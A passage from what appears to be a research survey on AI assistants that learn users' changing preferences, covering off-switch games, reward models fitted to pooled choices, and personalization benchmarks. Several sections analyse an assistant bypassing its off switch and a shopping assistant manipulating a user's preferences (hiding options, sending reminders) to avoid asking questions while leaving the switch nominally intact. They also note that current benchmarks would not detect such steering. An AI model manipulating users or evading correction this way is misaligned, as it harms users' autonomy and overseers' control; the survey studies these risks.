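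A designer could make the agent more deferential by assuming too much drift. At an assumed rate of 0.4, the agent values the same answer at 0.864. But it then follows the latest signal and gets no benefit from what the user told it earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same trade-off in the original game, where a robot that is too confident is hard to correct and one that isn't confident enough is of little use.

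Milli and colleagues tested robots that had the wrong list of what a person might care about. A robot whose list was too short obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose list included irrelevant items obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many items.

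They also propose a test for missing items. The robot obeys for the first few steps and checks whether each order would be the best one under some preference it can represent. If too many orders fail, it keeps obeying. This test would not reveal drift, because it considers each order separately. If the user orders A and later orders B, both orders can pass, even though the sequence shows that the user has changed.

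### When the agent knows something the user does not

Even a perfectly rational user may lack information that the agent has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has obtained code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

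| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. A user with version 1.0 says no, one with version 2.0 says yes, and the average result is 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, although both parties want the same outcome and neither makes mistakes.

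Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. A fully updated assistant comes close to the second case when the user's preference is constant. When the preference drifts, each change gives the user new private information, which the assistant lacks. But the assistant in the file example also has private information, so drift alone cannot guarantee deference.

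Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asked when the user knew only the first digit of the version number. When the user knew the full number, the best policy was to run one kind of code without asking, and the average result rose from 1 to 1.33. Letting the two exchange limited messages can also reduce deference, though an assistant that can tell the user everything it has observed can always defer.

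Garber and colleagues assume that there is a single round and that the agent incurs no penalty for asking the person. In their post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave show that small changes to either assumption, or to the assumption that the person is rational, can produce agents that resist correction. The two-option user changes the single-round assumption, since the agent has to decide again at every step.

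### Fixing the preference in place

While the user's preference drifts, the agent has a reason to keep asking about it. If the agent can stop the drift, it no longer needs the answers.

Suppose a shopping assistant can hide B and send reminders about A, which lowers the user's switch rate from 0.1 to 0.01. After a long run of A signals, the assistant's confidence that the user wants A, just before the next signal, is 0.987 instead of 0.872. A perfect answer about the user's preference is then worth only 0.027, and serving A without asking earns 0.973 per step instead of 0.743. The assistant gains this 0.230 per step by making the user less likely to change, without learning anything new about what the user wanted beforehand.

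If the agent can make the user want A permanently, it earns 1 at every step and never has to ask. If it instead asks a perfect question at every step, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it earns 0.95 per step. Over a hundred steps it loses 5 units of reward to questions, so making the preference permanent earns more if the penalty for doing so is less than 5.

This calculation uses the real-time objective of Carroll and colleagues. Their final-reward objective also rewards the agent for making the user's preference constant. Their initial-reward objective does not, but under it the agent stops deferring once it knows what the user wanted at the start, as it would if the preference never changed. The natural shifts objective gives the agent a reason to keep asking and not to interfere with the preference, because a user who now always wants A can no longer reveal what they would otherwise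 have wanted.

Neth sets aside the possibility that Rob's proposal changes what Alice wants, but warns that letting people switch agents off would not solve this problem. The shopping assistant can leave its off switch working, because once the user always wants A, they will approve every proposal to serve A.

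## Reward models trained on people whose context is hidden

The shopping assistant tracks one person, but developers usually train chat assistants on choices pooled from many people. They show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to the pooled choices and train the assistant to write answers that score highly. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the answer, but usually not who made each choice, when, or in what circumstances.

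*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It can be the identity of the person choosing, the instructions they received, a passing error of judgement, or the day of the week, if their preferences depend on it. In pooled data, a preference that changes over time therefore looks like any other disagreement.

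### Fitting scores to choices

The standard way to fit a reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores r of two answers into a probability:

P(a chosen over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, so only the difference between the scores matters.

For every recorded choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. The developer adjusts the scores until the total loss is as small as possible. Raising one option's score slightly changes the total loss in proportion to

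(comparisons the formula expects the option to win) − (comparisons it actually won),

so at the minimum these two numbers are equal for every option. If every pair comes up equally often, the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons gets the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the hidden context is. They call an option's average share of wins its Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates in an equivalent way.

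Suppose people rank three answers in the order A, B, C in 60 per cent of contexts and B, C, A in the other 40 per cent. They make no mistakes, and the developer collects the same number of choices for each pair. On average, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent. The fitted scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Actual share of choices | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
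|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model ranks B first even though people choose A over B 60 per cent of the time. A single score cannot represent an answer that is best in some contexts and worst in others. The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. A would rank first if C were left out of the data, or if the A–B comparison came up more than twice as often as each of the others.

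B is a reasonable choice, since it is never last. Whether B is better than A on average depends on how much people care, which their choices do not reveal. If first, second and third place are worth 2, 1 and 0, A averages 1.2 and B averages 1.4. If A is instead worth 3 to the people who rank it first, A averages 1.8, yet everyone makes the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The standard fit recovers it when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, but can fail when the context matters much more for some options than for others. In their example, most users of a college advice chatbot come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the reward model gives a lower score to information that a minority badly needs.

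People can also exploit the Borda count. If those who prefer A falsely claim to rank B last, A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, but B's share drops to 40 per cent, so A comes first.

### Two groups or one person who alternates

The 60 and 40 per cent could be two groups of people with fixed tastes, or one person who ranks A first on some days and B first on others. The pooled choices are identical, but an assistant should treat the two cases differently. It only has to learn once which group someone belongs to, but it has to keep checking what someone wants if their ranking changes.

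To tell the cases apart, the developer needs to know which choices came from the same user and when. Suppose each user answers the A–B question twice. The table shows how often the two answers agree.

| Source of the 60/40 split | Minutes apart | Months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups with fixed rankings | 100% | 100% |
| People whose context lasts for days | Nearly 100% | 52% |
| People whose context is new for every question | 52% | 52% |

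The 52 per cent is 0.6² + 0.4², the chance that two independent contexts match. Knowing who gave each answer is enough to tell the first row from the third, but telling the first from the second also requires questions that are far enough apart in time. If each person answers only once, neither identities nor times help. The last row also describes someone with a fixed preference for A who picks B by mistake 40 per cent of the time. Distinguishing changes in preference from errors therefore still requires the assumptions discussed for the pedestrian.

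### Giving each answer a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, at least reveals that something is missing. It replaces each answer's single score with a probability distribution over scores. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability that people choose a over b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

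where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

The categorical version can fit the three-answer example exactly. A scores 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, while B always scores 2 and C always scores 1. From A's wide spread, the developer can tell that its value depends on something the data leave out. More data would not narrow the spread, because it comes from that missing information.

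Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which standard applied to each choice. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often each model matched people's choices of the more helpful answer to harmless prompts.

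| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions judge each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which it falls below only 1 per cent of the time. An answer that is very helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it scores badly. When the new models used average scores instead, they did worse than the standard one, so the whole improvement came from this caution. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot with the new reward models. The lower rates therefore show what such training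 would reward, but not how a finished chatbot would behave.

The method also measures how much of the variation in scores the visible answers explain. For the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. A developer can detect the conflict from this drop without anyone labelling it, but cannot tell whether it comes from two standards, two groups or people who change their minds. An assistant also cannot tell from the range for A whether its current user is in a context where A is best.

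### One hidden variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, try to work out what each user wants. Their reward model r(s, z) scores an answer s given a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that summarises the user. It needs several choices from the same person:

1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a vector.
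2. A second network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's choices and outputs a bell curve over z.
3. The reward model draws a z from this curve and uses it to score new answers for that user.

Poddar and colleagues train both networks to maximise

(average log-probability of the user's choices, given z) − (divergence of the encoder's curve from a standard bell curve).

The first term rewards a z that predicts what the user will choose. The second discourages the encoder from storing more about the user than is needed for the predictions. The expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the choices, which would be too hard to compute directly because that requires averaging over every possible z.

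Their tests with language models used simulated users. One dataset concerns preferences among pets. In the others, each type of user always prefers the answer that scores higher on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Test | Bradley-Terry | Distributional | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only (GPT-2) | 63 | 71 | 100 |
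| Two types of user (GPT-2) | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Two types of user (Llama 2 7B) | 47 | 50 | 76 |
| Four types of user (GPT-2) | 53 | 53 | 61 |

The comparison favours the new method because Poddar and colleagues removed the answers on which all users agreed or had no preference. Without those answers, a model that gives every user the same scores can do little better than chance. With four types of user, the new method's advantage over Bradley-Terry fell from 25 points to 8. In separate robot simulations, choosing the most informative questions gave the same performance with half as many answers from the user.

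The encoder uses one z to explain all the choices it reads from a user, and the model assumes that z stays constant across them. An exact calculation with a constant z multiplies the probabilities of the choices, so their order doesn't matter. Suppose the two-option user gives six A signals followed by two B signals, each correct with probability 0.8. An agent that assumes a constant preference becomes 99.6 per cent confident in A, and would be just as confident if the B signals had come first. An agent that allows for a switch rate of 0.1 is 28 per cent confident in A if the B signals come last and 96 per cent confident if they come first. A developer could rerun the encoder on recent choices only, but would have to decide how many to keep.

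*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows a more basic fault in the 2024 method. Training can collapse, so that z carries no information about the user and the reward model ignores it. The paper tests for this by reversing a user's choices and checking whether the encoder's output changes, and it proposes a new training method based on the same comparison. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) still gives each user a single hidden vector.

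### Discounting old comparisons

If the developer knows when people made their choices, the simplest way to allow for change is to count old choices less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a version of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The method treats

τ × log(probability of the answer under the new model / its probability under the original model)

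as the answer's score, where τ is a constant, and puts the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Son and colleagues multiply the loss for a choice made at time t by γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. They call the result non-stationary direct preference optimization.

Suppose the data cover 100 time steps and preferences change at step 81. Without discounting older data, the steps after the change carry 20 per cent of the total weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per step, they carry 65 per cent.

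Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, using preference changes they had created themselves. In one test, the preferred answers to survey questions shifted gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted more than 60 per cent of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for the standard methods. Adding the date to the prompt did not help much. In another test, the labels switched suddenly from one automatic judge's to another's. The new method's lead reached about 20 points when the switch was recent and affected most answers. When nothing changed, it did as well as the standard method.

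In a third dataset, with sudden shifts between helpfulness and safety, they set γ using the known time of the change, which a developer with real data would have to estimate. Their theoretical guarantee similarly requires choosing γ based on a known limit on the total amount of drift. For a simplified class of models, the bound on lost reward scales with the inverse fourth root of the number of choices, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard results for fixed rewards need only four times as much.

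Discounting sometimes gives the same estimate as a belief update. In the earlier random-walk example, the Kalman filter eventually moved its estimate halfway to each new signal, so each signal gets half the weight of the next one, as in a discounted average with γ = 0.5. Discounting matches the belief update less closely for the two-option user. An agent could multiply the log-odds from old signals by 0.8 at each step, which is almost exactly what the belief update does when the agent is unsure. But after a long run of A signals, the discounting agent would be 99.9 per cent confident in A, compared with 96.4 per cent under the belief update, and it would need four B signals rather than two to change its mind.

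While the user is silent, a belief update makes the agent less sure over time of what the user wants, whereas discounting reduces the weight of all past choices by the same factor, which leaves the best-fitting scores unchanged. Discounting also handles recurring preferences badly. If someone wants A on weekdays and B at weekends, by Friday the discount has reduced the weight of last weekend's choices, although they are the best guide to Saturday.

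Son and colleagues' method also has no variable for the individual user. If the people answering this year differ from those who answered last year, the method discounts last year's answers even if nobody has changed their mind. The model stays fixed after training, so its responses to later users reflect the preferences of the most recent people in the data.

### How much people's answers change

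People's answers to the same question vary over time, but not always for reasons an assistant should follow. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Six questions appeared twice in every session, and on average participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were less consistent on questions that involved more trade-offs.

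Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). A Bradley-Terry model trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 most stable people. Its error rate also rose significantly with time since training in three of four tests.

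Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out which facts mattered to their decisions, in which case a developer should discount their earlier answers. Or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide. The choices alone do not show which explanation is right. Keswani and colleagues suggest also asking people for their reasons.

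### Assistants that read months of conversation

Newer assistants can read a user's past conversations instead of relying on a summary vector. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark that tests whether assistants notice changes in a user's preferences across these conversations. The language model GPT-4o invented 20 people, events in their lives and the resulting changes in their preferences, and then wrote more than 180 conversation histories of up to 60 sessions each. In one example, a user who loves pizza later mentions trying gluten-free food after discovering an allergy. The assistant has to choose the best of four replies to a new message, and the wrong ones rely on outdated or irrelevant facts.

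On PersonaMem, the best models of early 2025, including GPT-4.5, scored 52 per cent on histories of about 128,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The 15 models averaged 72 per cent at recalling why a preference had changed, but only 43 per cent at acknowledging the latest preference. *PGMem* (2026) still uses PersonaMem as a test, but those early scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

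*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) makes the change harder to infer. A simulated user goes through a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, and mentions it without saying what they now prefer. Each of the 4,245 questions follows a history of about six months and has five options. If the user's preference has changed, the old one is among them.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8 per cent, and ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Such low scores are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the old one 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. They were only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences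 than on unchanged ones, so changing preferences do not account for most of the benchmark's difficulty.

A smaller test with newer models gives stronger evidence that models have a specific problem inferring changes in preference. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent with the full history and 27.0 per cent with only the relevant conversations. Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 and 58.0 per cent. Removing irrelevant conversations therefore did not help, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points respectively. People can usually infer the new preference. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference on 87 per cent of 60 questions.

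Search tools did not solve the problem either. When Claude Opus 4.5 read ten messages selected by keyword search instead of the full history, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.2 per cent. A search for messages about debating style is unlikely to find the one about a promotion.

The event belongs in the prediction step of an assistance POMDP because it changes the probability that θ has moved. To set that probability, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. After 17.5 per cent of planned events, between two and five of six related preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. On average, such changes therefore affected any given preference after only about 6 to 15 per cent of events. An assistant that knows only that something has happened should usually keep its old belief, but if it learns that the user has a gluten allergy, it should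 change its belief about pizza at once. In the benchmark, 59 per cent of the questions concern changed preferences, so an assistant could score well even if it updates too readily.

Several other recent benchmarks also simulate preference changes. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) has more than 1,000 invented users who reveal their preferences indirectly. *EvoArena* (2026) changes a preference up to five times in succession, and *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) adds, modifies and deletes preferences. *CAPTURE* (2026) includes sudden, gradual and recurring changes, and users whose preferences differ between settings. It also includes a study of 40 real people over two to three weeks.

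Everyone in that study talked to the same neutral assistant, which kept no memory of them, so none of the compared systems could shape the histories used to test it. The histories in PersonaMem and HorizonBench are also complete before the tested model reads them. This makes comparisons fair, but it also means that the user's preferences can only drift on their own, without any influence from the tested system. An assistant that steered its users towards more predictable preferences would gain nothing on these tests, and the tests would not detect the steering.
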